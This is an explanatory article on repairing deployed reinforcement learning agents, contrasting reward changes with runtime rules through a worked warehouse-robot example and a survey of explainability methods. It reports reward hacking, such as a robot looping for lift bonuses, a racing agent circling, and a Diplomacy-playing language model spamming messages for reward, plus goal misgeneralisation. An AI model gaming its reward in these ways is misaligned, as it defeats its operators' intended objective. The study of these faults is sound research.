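# Correcting a Deployed Reinforcement Learning Agent: Changing Its Reward or Guiding It at Runtime

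## The two ways to correct a trained agent, and the faults they address

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Engineers use it for video games, robot control and simulated driving, and a trained agent might carry parcels around a warehouse. If an agent at work does something its operators do not want, they can change the score and retrain it, or leave it as it is and override some of its actions while it runs. They can also withdraw it from service, but then they lose its useful work too. Which repair makes sense depends largely on why the agent misbehaves, and operators often cannot tell that just by watching it.

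### The vocabulary

At any moment, a robot vacuum cleaner is in some *state*, made up of its position, its battery charge and the dirt its sensors detect. It takes an *action*, such as driving forward, turning or going back to the charger. The *reward function*, R, then returns a number for what happened, say +1 for each gram of dirt picked up and −5 for getting stuck under the sofa. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a gram of dirt picked up three steps from now counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73, of a gram picked up now. The *return* is the discounted sum of all the rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, and training searches for behaviour with a high average return. Together, the states, actions, probabilities of moving from state to state, rewards and discount factor form a *Markov decision process*.

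The *policy*, π, is the rule an agent learns in training, which maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Today it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. A policy is frozen if its weights do not change while it is in service. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If Q is 12 for heading into the kitchen and 7 for heading into the bedroom, an agent whose policy picks the action with the highest value goes to the kitchen.

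Q-values are forecasts of the written reward, so if that reward has no penalty for noise at midnight, the Q-values won't include one. The written reward is a proxy for the intended objective, which is what the operators want.

### Two repairs

Reward modification replaces R with R + g and trains a new policy on the sum. The correction g adds or subtracts reward on particular transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. For the vacuum cleaner, g might be −3 for every minute it runs after ten at night. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that any true reward can be written this way, because g can be the difference between the true reward and the proxy R. Finding g can still be hard, but they hypothesize that it can often be zero for nearly all transitions, because a few over-rewarded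 transitions may be enough to ruin a policy.

Runtime guidance leaves the policy unchanged. At each step the policy proposes an action a in the current state s, and the system executes G(s, a), where G is the guiding rule. Where the rule does not apply, G(s, a) is a. A very simple G is the kind of look-up table that *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes. If the current state matches an entry, the system executes the stored action, and otherwise it executes the policy's own. This is called action steering, and it differs from a shield, which only blocks actions.

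*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) combines steering and blocking. At every step, the program collects the rules whose conditions hold in the current state. If the positive rules ("go north") recommend exactly one action, the program executes it. Otherwise, it sets the Q-value of every forbidden action to minus infinity and takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value, or a random action if all are forbidden. This G reads the agent's Q-values for all actions in the current state as well as the proposed action, so it needs more access to the agent than a plain override does.

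After reward modification, the new policy runs without extra components, but retraining may have changed every weight, which can alter behaviour that nobody complained about. Runtime guidance leaves the reward and the weights unchanged. In a state where no rule applies, the agent chooses as it did before, although an earlier override may have led it to a state it would never otherwise have reached. The policy also still ranks actions as it did before, so the unwanted behaviour returns when someone switches the guide off.

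Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two approaches. They learn a reward model from demonstrations, keep it fixed, and subtract reward near states that a checker has flagged. A policy trained afterwards has less incentive to enter those states, but it may still do so if they lead to enough reward elsewhere, so they describe the patch as "a soft correction mechanism, not a formal safety shield". A shield acts immediately and without exception, but it has to run its check at every step. That takes little compute for a fixed rule, but a lot of compute or time if the check requires running a simulator or asking a person. A patch needs the checker's judgement only once, while engineers are building it. This last advantage is not yet shown experimentally, since all the checkers in their experiments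 were programmed ones that took little compute.

### One place to stand

Changing an agent's reward and guiding it at runtime are more alike than they look. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) puts the human between the agent and its environment, in the form of a "protocol program" that controls the states the agent observes, the actions that reach the environment, and the rewards that come back. The program can alter rewards, which is reward shaping, or stop actions, which is action pruning. Neither requires knowing how the agent works inside, hence "agent-agnostic".

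In their lava example, a program does both in one step. An agent on a grid earns +1 at the goal and −200 in a lava pit. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the program blocks the move, reports that the agent hasn't moved, and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent never enters the lava, and it becomes less likely to try again. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) also treats a blocked action as strong negative feedback.

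Abel and colleagues had in mind agents that were still learning, but once the policy is frozen, a reward has no effect because no update follows. The operator can then usefully control little besides the agent's actions, and doing so is runtime guidance. Reward modification requires restarting training so that the reward can affect the policy again.

They also worked out how much information a pruning program needs. Suppose its designer has estimates of the best achievable Q-values that are never off by more than β, and the program removes every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. The best action always survives, because at worst its estimate is β too low and a rival's is β too high. Any surviving action is at most 4β worse than the best. However, "best" here means best under the written reward, so if that reward is wrong, the program will protect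 the wrong action just as reliably.

### Three kinds of fault, and a test

The vacuum cleaner can go wrong in at least three ways. It might tip out its bin and pick up the same dirt again, because it earns +1 for each gram even if it has collected that dirt before. This is a *reward fault*, where the unwanted behaviour earns more than the wanted behaviour. It might ignore a filthy bedroom because it seldom got that far in training. This is a *learning fault*, because cleaning the bedroom would earn more but the agent has not learned to do it. Or it might stall on a new thick carpet because it never trained on a floor like it, which is a *shift fault*.

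A bad reward and failed training can look the same from the outside. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) notes that when a policy trained on a reward learned from data fails at its task, it is often unclear whether the reward was bad or training failed to produce a good policy for it. Explanation methods, which report patterns in what an agent does, can locate the unwanted behaviour without showing which fault caused it. To settle that question, or at least mostly settle it, one can write down the unwanted and the wanted behaviour, score both under the current reward, and see which earns more.

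Jueng (2026) gives a clear example in *Q-Learning Lab*, a teaching tool for beginners. An agent on a five-by-five grid loses 0.1 per step, earns 10 at a goal eight steps away, and can end the episode early by falling into a pit four steps away. The discount factor is 0.95. Jueng first set the pit's reward to +5, and in all ten training runs the agent learned to head for the pit. This was the worse choice under the reward it was trained on, since from the start the walk to the goal is worth 6.38 and the walk to the pit only about 4.0. The pit was close and ended the episode, so the agent rarely got far enough to discover the goal. Jueng admits to having at first misread this as the agent exploiting its reward. After Jueng raised the pit's reward to +20, all ten runs again ended there, but the walk to the pit was now worth 16.86 and was the correct solution to the problem as written. The pit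 becomes the better choice when its reward exceeds 7.774.

On a grid this small, a computer can find the best possible policy and compare the agent with it, but nobody can do that for a car. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests the easier test of taking a recorded run that contains the unwanted behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and scoring both versions with the reward function. The paper also compares two hypothetical drives, one in which the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Of the nine published reward functions described in enough detail to calculate both scores, seven scored the crash higher.

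The test can reveal a fault in the reward, but it can't rule out every fault. If the unwanted behaviour scores higher than the wanted one, the reward is at fault and more training won't fix it. If the wanted behaviour scores higher, the reward doesn't have this particular fault, but some third behaviour that nobody listed might still score higher than both. The discount factor can also change the result. In Jueng's grid with a pit worth +9, the pit scores higher with a discount factor of 0.95 (7.43 to 6.38), but the goal scores higher without discounting (9.3 to 8.7). Knox and colleagues left discounting out because they considered it an aid to training, not part of the task. But explaining what a particular agent was pushed towards requires the discount factor it was trained with.

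### Why the fault suggests the repair

A reward fault calls for a new reward, because better training on the flawed one can make the agent's behavior worse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with deliberately flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability, for instance by using larger networks or longer training. The more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one, sometimes with a sudden drop past a certain level of capability. Scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the intended objective is called *reward hacking*. It happens when an agent is capable enough to exploit a reward fault. A common example is a racing agent that circles through checkpoints for points and never finishes. A guide can still block the circling, as long as its rule doesn't come from the agent's Q-values,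 which are high for circling.

When an agent has a learning fault, its reward is already right, and rewriting it risks spoiling a sound objective. The obvious cure is more exploration or more training. Runtime guidance is an alternative, since somebody who knows the better action can supply it directly. Tappler and colleagues found a learning fault among the weaknesses of agents playing Pac-Man, which had not reliably learned to stop walking into walls in every direction, although each wasted step lost them a point. A carefully chosen change to the reward can also help. Abel and colleagues describe a form of shaping that adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to each reward, where φ is any score the designer gives to states and s′ is the state that follows s. Along a route these terms cancel in pairs, leaving essentially a constant fixed by the starting state, so the added rewards can speed up learning without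 changing which policy is best.

Shift faults are harder to identify, because the score test, run under the new conditions, will often give the same answer as for a learning fault. A further check is to put the agent back in its training conditions and see whether the fault disappears. If it does, the next question is whether the agent has become incompetent or is competently doing the wrong thing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls the first case capability misgeneralisation. The second is *goal misgeneralisation*, which Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define as competent pursuit of an undesired goal that led to good performance in training and leads to bad performance in new situations. It can happen even when the reward is correct. In an example that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes, an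 agent earned reward if and only if it collected a coin, but it learned to run to the end of the level because the two went together in training.

Raising the reward for the coin would not correct that agent if the training levels stayed the same, because running to the end would still collect the larger reward. The agent needs either training levels where running to the end doesn't collect the coin, or a guide that can detect the coin. The robot that is clumsy on carpet needs practice there, and a rule that keeps it off carpet in the meantime.

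The categories overlap, and an agent can have more than one fault at once. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that designers check a reward against the situations they have in mind, so the same reward can go wrong on, say, a type of terrain they never considered. Such a fault appears only when conditions change, but the score test on the new terrain will still trace it to the reward, which is what needs repair.

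The distinction between reward faults and learning faults also determines how to interpret a published improvement. Tappler and colleagues kept a rule if it raised the reward the agent had trained on. This test can reveal learning faults but not reward faults, because a rule that stopped an agent from exploiting its reward would lower the score and be discarded. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured their repaired policies by a separate true reward, which the agents did not train on, so readers can infer very little about one measure from a gain on the other.

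## A worked example of both repairs

In this invented example, a warehouse robot has to bring one parcel to a loading dock. It starts beside the parcel and lifts it. Lifting the parcel earns +1. The robot must then move twice and deliver the parcel, which earns +5 and ends the episode. While carrying the parcel, it can also wait or put the parcel down, and it can lift the parcel again from wherever it left it. All other actions earn 0, each action takes one time step, and the discount factor is 0.9. We assume that training works perfectly, so the robot always takes the action with the highest value and any fault must come from something other than training.

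### The fault

A straight delivery brings +1 at once and +5 three steps later, so it is worth 1 + 0.9³ × 5 = 1 + 0.729 × 5 = 4.645. But the designers attached the +1 to every lift, not just the first. If the robot lifts the parcel and puts it down over and over without end, it earns +1 every second step. The robot is back where it began after two steps, so the value of this loop, L, satisfies L = 1 + 0.81L, which gives L = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.263. The loop is worth more than a straight delivery, so the robot never delivers the parcel.

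The same sum works for any cycle. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a paper on navigation rewards, applies it to an agent that moves back and forth between two neighbouring cells. Each lap takes six steps and gives a reward of at most 0.118, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the laps add up to at most about 2.0.

The loop scores 5.263 and straight delivery scores 4.645, so by the score test this is a reward fault. A time limit would not fix it, because even one extra lift before delivering raises the return from 4.645 to 1 + 0.81 × 4.645 = 4.762. A robot with a deadline would fit in as many lifts as it could and then deliver. The discount factor matters more. At 0.85, straight delivery scores 4.07 and the loop 3.60, and the loop scores higher only from about 0.88, so engineers who tested this reward with a slightly lower discount factor would have seen nothing wrong.

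Russell and Norvig describe a case similar to this robot in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their introduction to artificial intelligence, where a vacuum cleaner tips out its dirt to collect it again. Agents have also circled for points in practice. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that found a lagoon where it could hit three targets each time they reappeared, and that scored on average 20 percent more than human players. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for heading towards a goal but did not punish it for heading away. The rider circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

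### The reward patch

The robot's logs show repeated put-downs, so the obvious reward patch is to subtract 1 for each. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that when a reward function ranks two runs in the wrong order, one can either lower the reward of the bad run or raise that of the good one. Their method favours lowering, and it also tries to avoid changing the rewards for steps in the good run. The robot lifts in both runs but puts down only in the bad one, so their method would probably produce much the same patch.

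Under the patched reward, the loop's discounted return is 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − 0.729 + … = 1/1.9 ≈ 0.526. The straight delivery involves no put-downs, so its return is still 4.645, and the retrained robot delivers. A penalty of 1 per put-down is larger than necessary, since anything above 0.1305 would be enough.

Suppose a person wants to get past the robot just after it has lifted the parcel. The aisle is narrow, so the person can pass only if the robot puts the parcel down for one step. The robot can do that, or it can move on and push past the person. Nobody anticipated this situation when writing the reward, so the person's presence doesn't change the reward for either choice. The table gives the value of both choices under the original reward and under four repairs, assuming perfect training in each case.

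| Reward | Put the parcel down | Push past |
|---|---|---|
| Original: +1 per lift, +5 for delivery | 4.737 | 4.263 |
| Original, with a charge of 1 per put-down | 3.181 | 4.050 |
| Original, without the lift bonus | 3.281 | 4.050 |
| Original, with delivery raised to +6 | 4.837 | 4.860 |
| Original, with the lift bonus made potential-based | 2.281 | 3.050 |

The old robot puts the parcel down, which is worth 0.9 × 5.263 = 4.737 because the loop continues one step later. Moving on is worth only 0.9 × 4.737 = 4.263, because the robot would put the parcel down after one move and start looping again. It would put the parcel down in an empty aisle too, although an onlooker might think it was being polite.

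The patched robot pushes past instead of giving way. Just after the lift, moving on leads to a delivery two steps later, worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. Giving way brings a penalty of 1 for the put-down and a reward of 0.9 for the second lift, and the delayed delivery is worth 3.2805, for a total of 3.18. The patch stopped the loop, but it also stopped the robot from giving way, which it had done only because of the faulty bonus.

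Deleting the lift bonus may be a less clumsy patch, and it follows Russell and Norvig's advice to reward what one actually wants in the environment, not how one thinks the agent should behave. The robot then delivers, since looping earns nothing, but it still pushes past the person because doing so scores 4.05, against 3.28 for the alternative. Raising the delivery reward gives the same outcome by a narrow margin.

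Tuning these numbers cannot help. As long as the reward takes no account of the person, putting the parcel down is worth exactly as much with somebody waiting as with nobody there. If the robot delivers at all, then just after the lift it must value moving on more than putting the parcel down, whether or not somebody is in the way. With the put-down charge, for instance, the robot stops looping and stops giving way at the same value, 0.1305.

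This holds even for potential-based shaping, which uses state scores φ and leaves the best policy unchanged. In the last row of the table it replaces the lift bonus, with φ at 1 while the robot is carrying the parcel and 0 otherwise. The robot then receives 0.9 for lifting the parcel, −1 for putting it down, −0.1 for each further step carrying it, and 4 instead of 5 for delivering it. The discounted return from lifting and dropping is now 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 per cycle. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that under such shaping no policy can raise its return by looping, although single steps of the loop may still earn a reward. But the unshaped reward, +5 for delivery alone, favours pushing past by 0.77, so the shaped version does too.

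Knox and colleagues warn that leaving something out of a reward amounts to indifference towards it. They also found a penalty similar to the put-down charge in one of the published driving rewards, which penalises changing lanes. This would discourage a car from moving to a lane further from a pedestrian, even though it seems a harmless way to get steady driving.

A penalty has also made an agent treat a bystander worse in a laboratory experiment. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while an agent walks to its goal. Without a penalty, the agent leaves the dish alone. They then added a penalty for making the starting state unreachable, which was meant to prevent damage. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent now took the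 dish off the belt. The warehouse case is milder because the robot gains nothing from the person's trouble, but in both cases a term that engineers added to prevent one harm caused another. Changing a reward can cause new harms for several general reasons, and the parcel robot illustrates only one of them.

The direct remedy is to change the reward so that it penalizes the agent for pushing past the person. The penalty has to exceed the difference between 4.05 and 3.1805, so with the put-down patch in place it works only above 0.87. If the designers had deleted the lift bonus instead, 0.77 would be enough. A penalty of 0.8 would therefore work with the bonus deleted but fail with the patch, so the designers couldn't tell from its value alone whether it was large enough.

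### The runtime rule

Suppose the operators keep the original robot with its frozen policy and forbid put-downs while it runs. They need one negative rule of the kind Tappler and colleagues use. Whenever the robot is carrying the parcel, the rule blocks the put-down, and the robot takes the best of its other actions.

Just after the lift, those are moving and waiting. Moving has a stored value of 0.9 × 4.737 = 4.263, for the reason given above. Waiting leaves the robot where it is, ready to put the parcel down one step later, so its stored value is also 4.263. The two actions tie because both values are based on the robot soon resuming a loop that the rule has made impossible.

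What happens next depends on how the program breaks ties. If it takes the first action on its list and waiting comes first, the robot waits, faces the same tie again, and never delivers the parcel. If it breaks ties at random, the robot waits one step on average before moving. After its first move, moving on is worth 4.5 against 4.263 for waiting, so the tie is gone and the robot delivers one step later. A real policy is usually a neural network whose values are slightly off, so an exact tie is unlikely. But if the error favours waiting by even a thousandth, it will do so every time the network sees that state, and the robot will still be stuck.

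Recomputing the values with the rule in force breaks the tie. Moving is then worth 4.05, since it leads to a delivery, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 4.05 = 3.645. But this requires retraining with the old reward and a shorter list of actions, so the policy is no longer frozen.

Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) give a similar example in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, but there the loss is permanent. Their agent walks through a small tree of choices, and the branch with the highest return, +3, leads through a forbidden state. The agent learns without knowing about the ban, and a filter then blocks the forbidden step when the agent reaches it. By then the agent has already turned towards the +3, and the best it can still get is +1. Another branch at the earlier fork would have given it +2, and the agent found that branch when they put the ban into the learning update itself. Acting on out-of-date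 values like this is a common weakness of runtime guidance. The parcel robot is less affected because it can still reach the dock however long it waits.

The rule also fails when the person needs to get past. The old robot would have put the parcel down and let the person through, but the rule forbids that, so the robot now either pushes past or blocks the aisle.

This time, however, the correction takes one line and no retraining: the ban does not apply if a person is waiting. The robot then chooses by its stored values, which are 4.737 for putting the parcel down and 4.263 for the alternatives, so it puts the parcel down and gives way. Its old preference for put-downs is useful in this case. The ban applies again once the person has gone and the robot has lifted the parcel.

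Researchers have built guides that allow such exceptions. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) discusses a supervisor by Neufeld and colleagues for a trained Pac-Man agent, in a variant of the game where eating ghosts is forbidden. The supervisor's norms are defeasible, meaning they hold in general but allow exceptions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the same kind of supervisor to check the agent's compliance during test games. There the norm is a duty of benevolence, and further norms define what breaches it, such as eating a person. An engineer can change the standard by editing those definitions, without changing the agent.

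A one-line rule is easy to add, but it can still be the wrong rule. In the scheme of Tappler and colleagues, a positive rule overrides a ban when it is the only positive rule that applies, so the operators could write the exception as "put the parcel down if a person is waiting". If they then fix the stalling with another positive rule, "move if carrying", the two rules recommend different actions when a person is in the aisle. The program then enforces neither and applies only the bans, which again forbid the robot from putting the parcel down. A ban on waiting would have fixed the stalling without this conflict, but it would also keep the robot from stopping when it should.

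### The same pattern, written down twice

Both repairs came from the observation that the robot keeps putting the parcel down. The engineers concluded that putting the parcel down is bad, so they penalized it in one repair and banned it in the other. That conclusion was true of everything in their logs, which came from empty aisles, but it was false as soon as somebody needed to pass, so choosing the other method would not have helped. The obvious exception is to lift the penalty or the ban whenever a person is waiting, but with either method, a worker who stands beside the robot stacking shelves would then set off the loop again.

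The repairs differ in how noticeable their failures are. When the patched robot shoulders past somebody, it still delivers on time and collects the full 4.645. None of the numbers the engineers track gets worse, so they will hear of it from the person. The robot under the rule may push past someone too without affecting those numbers, but it may instead stop while holding a parcel, which somebody will notice within the hour. The program can also log every put-down it blocks, so the engineers at least have a list of moments to look at.

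The two repairs differ more in how much work the next correction takes. To teach the patched robot to behave politely around people, the engineers have to give it some way of sensing them, include people in its training, choose a charge above 0.87, train again and check that the new policy still does everything the old one did well. The 0.87 threshold also depends on the delivery reward. If the company later raises that reward to +10, the charge has to exceed 1.64, so a charge that used to work can stop working even though nobody changed it. The runtime exception needs none of this, and it can use a separate camera if the policy has no input for people. But the camera has to work at every step for as long as the robot is in service, and the rule leaves the robot's learned value for the loop at 5.263.

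## How explanations reveal patterns, and how far the patterns can be trusted

The parcel robot's habit of putting the parcel down is easy to see, but most faults are harder to find. A driving agent may misbehave only in one lane and only beside another car, and nobody can find the reason by reading the weights of its neural network. Researchers have built many methods that report patterns in an agent's behaviour. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts the methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. An engineer with a faulty agent will care more about what a method produces. A few outputs are almost runtime rules already, while others point to a term in the reward, or only to a place worth investigating.

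### What each method hands over

A *saliency map* colours the parts of an agent's input image that influenced its decision. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues make these maps by blurring one small patch of the game screen at a time and colouring each patch by how much the blur changes the network's output. One aim was to show whether an agent makes its decisions for the right reasons. Suppose a driving agent brakes and the map highlights a billboard. The engineers might suspect that the billboard caused the braking, but the map doesn't show them a better action to substitute or a reward term to change. They would probably retrain the agent on roads with more varied billboards and leave the reward as it was.

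Other methods pick out decisive moments. HIGHLIGHTS ranks moments of an agent's play by importance and shows the top ones as short video clips. StateMask, which Cheng and colleagues describe, trains a second network to replace the agent's action with a random one at some steps while changing the final reward as little as possible. The steps where the network has to keep the agent's own action are the critical ones. Engineers can use either method to see when to step in, but not what the agent should do instead. StateMask also measures importance by reward, so if the reward is faulty, it marks steps that are critical to the wrong objective. For the parcel robot, it would mark the steps that keep the loop going.

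*Reward decomposition* splits a Q-value into the parts that come from each term of the reward. Suppose the parcel robot, with its original reward, has carried the parcel one of the two steps to the dock. Putting the parcel down has a Q-value of 4.737, all of it from future lifts, and moving on has a Q-value of 4.5, all of it from the delivery. The engineer can see that the lift bonus gives putting the parcel down the higher value, and so knows which term to change.

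Having a guide choose actions by the delivery part alone would not replace retraining. It would work one step from the dock, but just after the first lift the delivery part is zero for every action, so the guide would have no basis for choosing. This is because the values assume that the robot will keep following its own policy, which never delivers. The robot needs new values, and it can only get them by training on a changed reward. A decomposition also covers only the reward terms that somebody wrote. If a person were waiting in the aisle, it would still list only lifts and deliveries.

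*Distillation* turns a policy into something people can read. A program records which actions the agent takes in many different states and fits a decision tree that predicts them, as the method VIPER does. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if carrying the parcel, put it down". For runtime guidance, the guiding rule G needs a condition that a program can check at every step and an action to execute. The tree supplies the condition, so the engineer only has to replace the tree's action, for example by changing "put it down" to "move" or "forbidden". LEGIBLE, the method of Tappler and colleagues, builds its guides from such rules.

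But the tree only imitates the agent, so a rule in the tree may not describe how the agent behaves. Saulières calls such imitations surrogate models and lists 34 works on them. Another 54 works avoid this mismatch by making the policy itself readable.

With all these methods, the designer decides what the user sees, whereas *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) lets the user request clips of particular behaviour. The system runs the agent many times and labels every frame with simple facts chosen by an expert, such as "lane 1" or "behind a car". The user then picks from menus how a clip should start, how it should end, and what should change or stay the same in between. For example, a user might request clips in which the car starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and stays behind another car throughout. The system translates the query into a formula of temporal logic, a notation for statements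 about the order of events. It reads the recordings forwards until a match is complete, then backwards to find where the match began. The search takes about a fifth of a second on average.

If every clip that matches the query "lane 2, above a car" ends in a crash, that query can be the condition of a runtime rule. It could also mark the transitions on which to subtract reward. But users can only build queries from terms the expert defined. The menus for the highway game allowed 30,000 different queries, and none concerned speed, which several users wanted to ask about.

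### Duplicate messages in a game of Diplomacy

An explanation method can also reveal a fault that nobody was looking for. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the large language model Qwen3-235B-A22B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and then move their armies. The main term of the reward gave 1.0 for each supply centre, a territory that counts towards winning. To encourage negotiation, the reward also included 0.02 for each message sent while armies were moving. Fifty messages therefore earned as much as the main term gave for a captured centre.

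To find out what the model had learned, the researchers gave 900 of its game records, from a training run in which it improved, to a different language model. They then analysed the second model's internal activity as it read them, rather than the trained model's own activity. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's internal activity down into a large number of features, few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as royal titles. The autoencoder used here had about 262,000 features. For each one, a program measured how active it was in the agent's own messages and reasoning, and correlated that with the training step. A feature that becomes more active during training marks something that the agent does more and more. A language model then described the features, rated how interesting they were, and grouped related ones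 into hypotheses.

One of the features marked duplicate messages, which was unsurprising given the bonus. But Yan and colleagues also checked the examples by hand and found that the agent had started writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no reward. The features for the two habits were closely correlated, and a keyword search of the records confirmed both habits.

They describe this as reward hacking that overflows into "structurally similar but unrewarded actions", but they did not test why it happens. The training algorithm may be one cause. It compares each game's total reward with the average of a group of 16 and reinforces everything the agent did in the better games. If those games were full of repeated messages, any repeated diary entries in them would have been reinforced too. Or the agent may have learned to repeat itself whichever tool it was using.

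Removing the message bonus is the obvious change to the reward, and it might stop both habits. But it might stop only the repeated messages, because the reward has no term for diary entries that the engineers could remove. A runtime filter that discards exact repeats would stop both, and the engineers would not need to know why the agent started repeating diary entries.

The same method found a different kind of fault in a second run, where the agent's score stopped improving because it never learned to use the tool that ends a phase of the game. The feature for using the tool correctly differed between the two runs from training step 6, three steps before their rewards diverged. This looks like a learning fault, since the run that learned to use the tool later scored higher. Both faults appeared as a feature that changed or failed to change during training. Someone had to read the reward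 function to tell that one fault came from the reward and the other did not.

Yan and colleagues also tested some of their findings at inference time, without further training. They added ten of the behaviours they had found to the original Qwen model's instructions for playing France. With these additions the model, which had never trained on the game, scored 43.65 on average, against 38.20 with the standard instructions, a gain of 14.2 percent. They report ten games per version and a statistically significant difference (t = 2.91, p = 0.006). These figures are not quite consistent. If the reported spreads of 8.06 and 2.24 are standard deviations, a t of 2.91 requires twenty games per version. With ten, t is about 2.06 and p is slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

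Even if the gain is solid, it comes from giving useful advice to a model that had not learned the game, so it doesn't show that the behaviours caused the trained agent's success. The model was given all ten behaviours at once, so nobody knows which of them helped. Nobody removed the message bonus and retrained the agent to see whether the duplicates stopped, either. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that causal relationships remain "largely untested" in their work.

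### Testing whether a pattern is the cause

Other researchers have been less cautious. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found that 46 claims about agents relied on saliency maps. Forty of the claims were explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three had further experimental evidence, which in one case consisted of more saliency maps.

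Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Trained agents often open a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball reach the top layers, and saliency maps can light up around the tunnel. Many people concluded that the agents had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should move when the tunnel does. The researchers used a version of the game that let them set the position of every object, and mirrored the wall so that the tunnel was on the other side. The bright pattern did not carry over to the new tunnel, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle as well, so the change in the tunnel's position relative to the ball and paddle could not explain why the pattern failed to move.

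This test changes the game itself, and the mirrored wall it produces is an ordinary game situation. A saliency method changes only the picture, and blurring a patch produces a screen that the game could never show, so the network's reaction may mean little. Atrey and colleagues recommend treating a saliency map as a source of hypotheses and stating each one precisely enough to be refuted. A hypothesis should say which objects stand out, what the agent has therefore learned, and how it behaves as a result. One claim in their survey was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and they could not see what observation would refute it. The claim that the parcel robot has learned to give way is easier to refute, because the robot also puts the parcel down in an empty aisle.

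Another way to check an explanation is to plant a fault and see whether people can find it. Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, did this with the game Space Invaders. Their method produces a slightly altered screen on which the agent would have acted differently. It shifts the network's internal representation of the current screen just enough to make another action the most likely. A second network then draws the screen that matches the new representation.

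The researchers needed several attempts to plant a fault that people would miss without help. An agent that could see only half the screen played only in that half, and one that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. People noticed faults like these unaided. The researchers finally hid the agent's own ship from it. This agent scored almost as well as a normal one, and people could not tell the two apart by watching them play.

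In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) report that the share of non-experts who recognised the faulty agent rose from 57 to 90 percent when they could see the altered screens. With only two agents to choose from, 57 percent is not far above guessing. The improvement is good evidence that an explanation can expose a fault that neither the score nor the behaviour reveals. But picking out the faulty agent is easier than knowing how to fix it. The agent's reward was correct, so changing it would not have helped, and a runtime rule would have needed to get the ship's position from another source. The agent needed the missing part of its input back, and probably more training.

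Amitai and colleagues gave people the harder task of finding what triggers a fault. Their simulated car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. Then a second policy took over and tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students watched two videos of the fault and suggested possible triggers. Eight of them then used ASQ-IT to check their ideas, and the other five used HIGHLIGHTS. An unrelated answer scored 0, a partly correct one 1, and the exact trigger 3.

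The average score rose from 1.0 to 1.88 with ASQ-IT and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 with HIGHLIGHTS. With only eight ASQ-IT users and five HIGHLIGHTS users, these changes could be due to chance, and the scoring exaggerates the fall. A first answer earned 2 points if it listed the exact trigger among several guesses, but the final answer had to be a single guess, so nobody could score 2 at the end. Three HIGHLIGHTS users had started with 2 points, compared with one ASQ-IT user.

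The users' mistakes are more informative than the averages. Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users named the right trigger at the start, but three of the five later rejected it for a vaguer one. They could not ask for clips that might prove them wrong, and one said that watching the same behaviour again would not help "because I need to refute". The clips tended to show moments close to a crash and did not always include the trigger. A decisive moment can come well after the event that caused it, so a guide that steps in at that moment may be too late.

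Even the exact trigger would not make a good runtime rule by itself. Once the car is in lane 2 above another car, the second policy takes over, and it would stay in control after a rule overrode one action in that state. The rule would have to keep the car out of that position, or take over the driving for as long as the second policy was active. An engineer needs to understand how the fault works, as well as when it starts, to know this.

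### Judging an explanation by the repair

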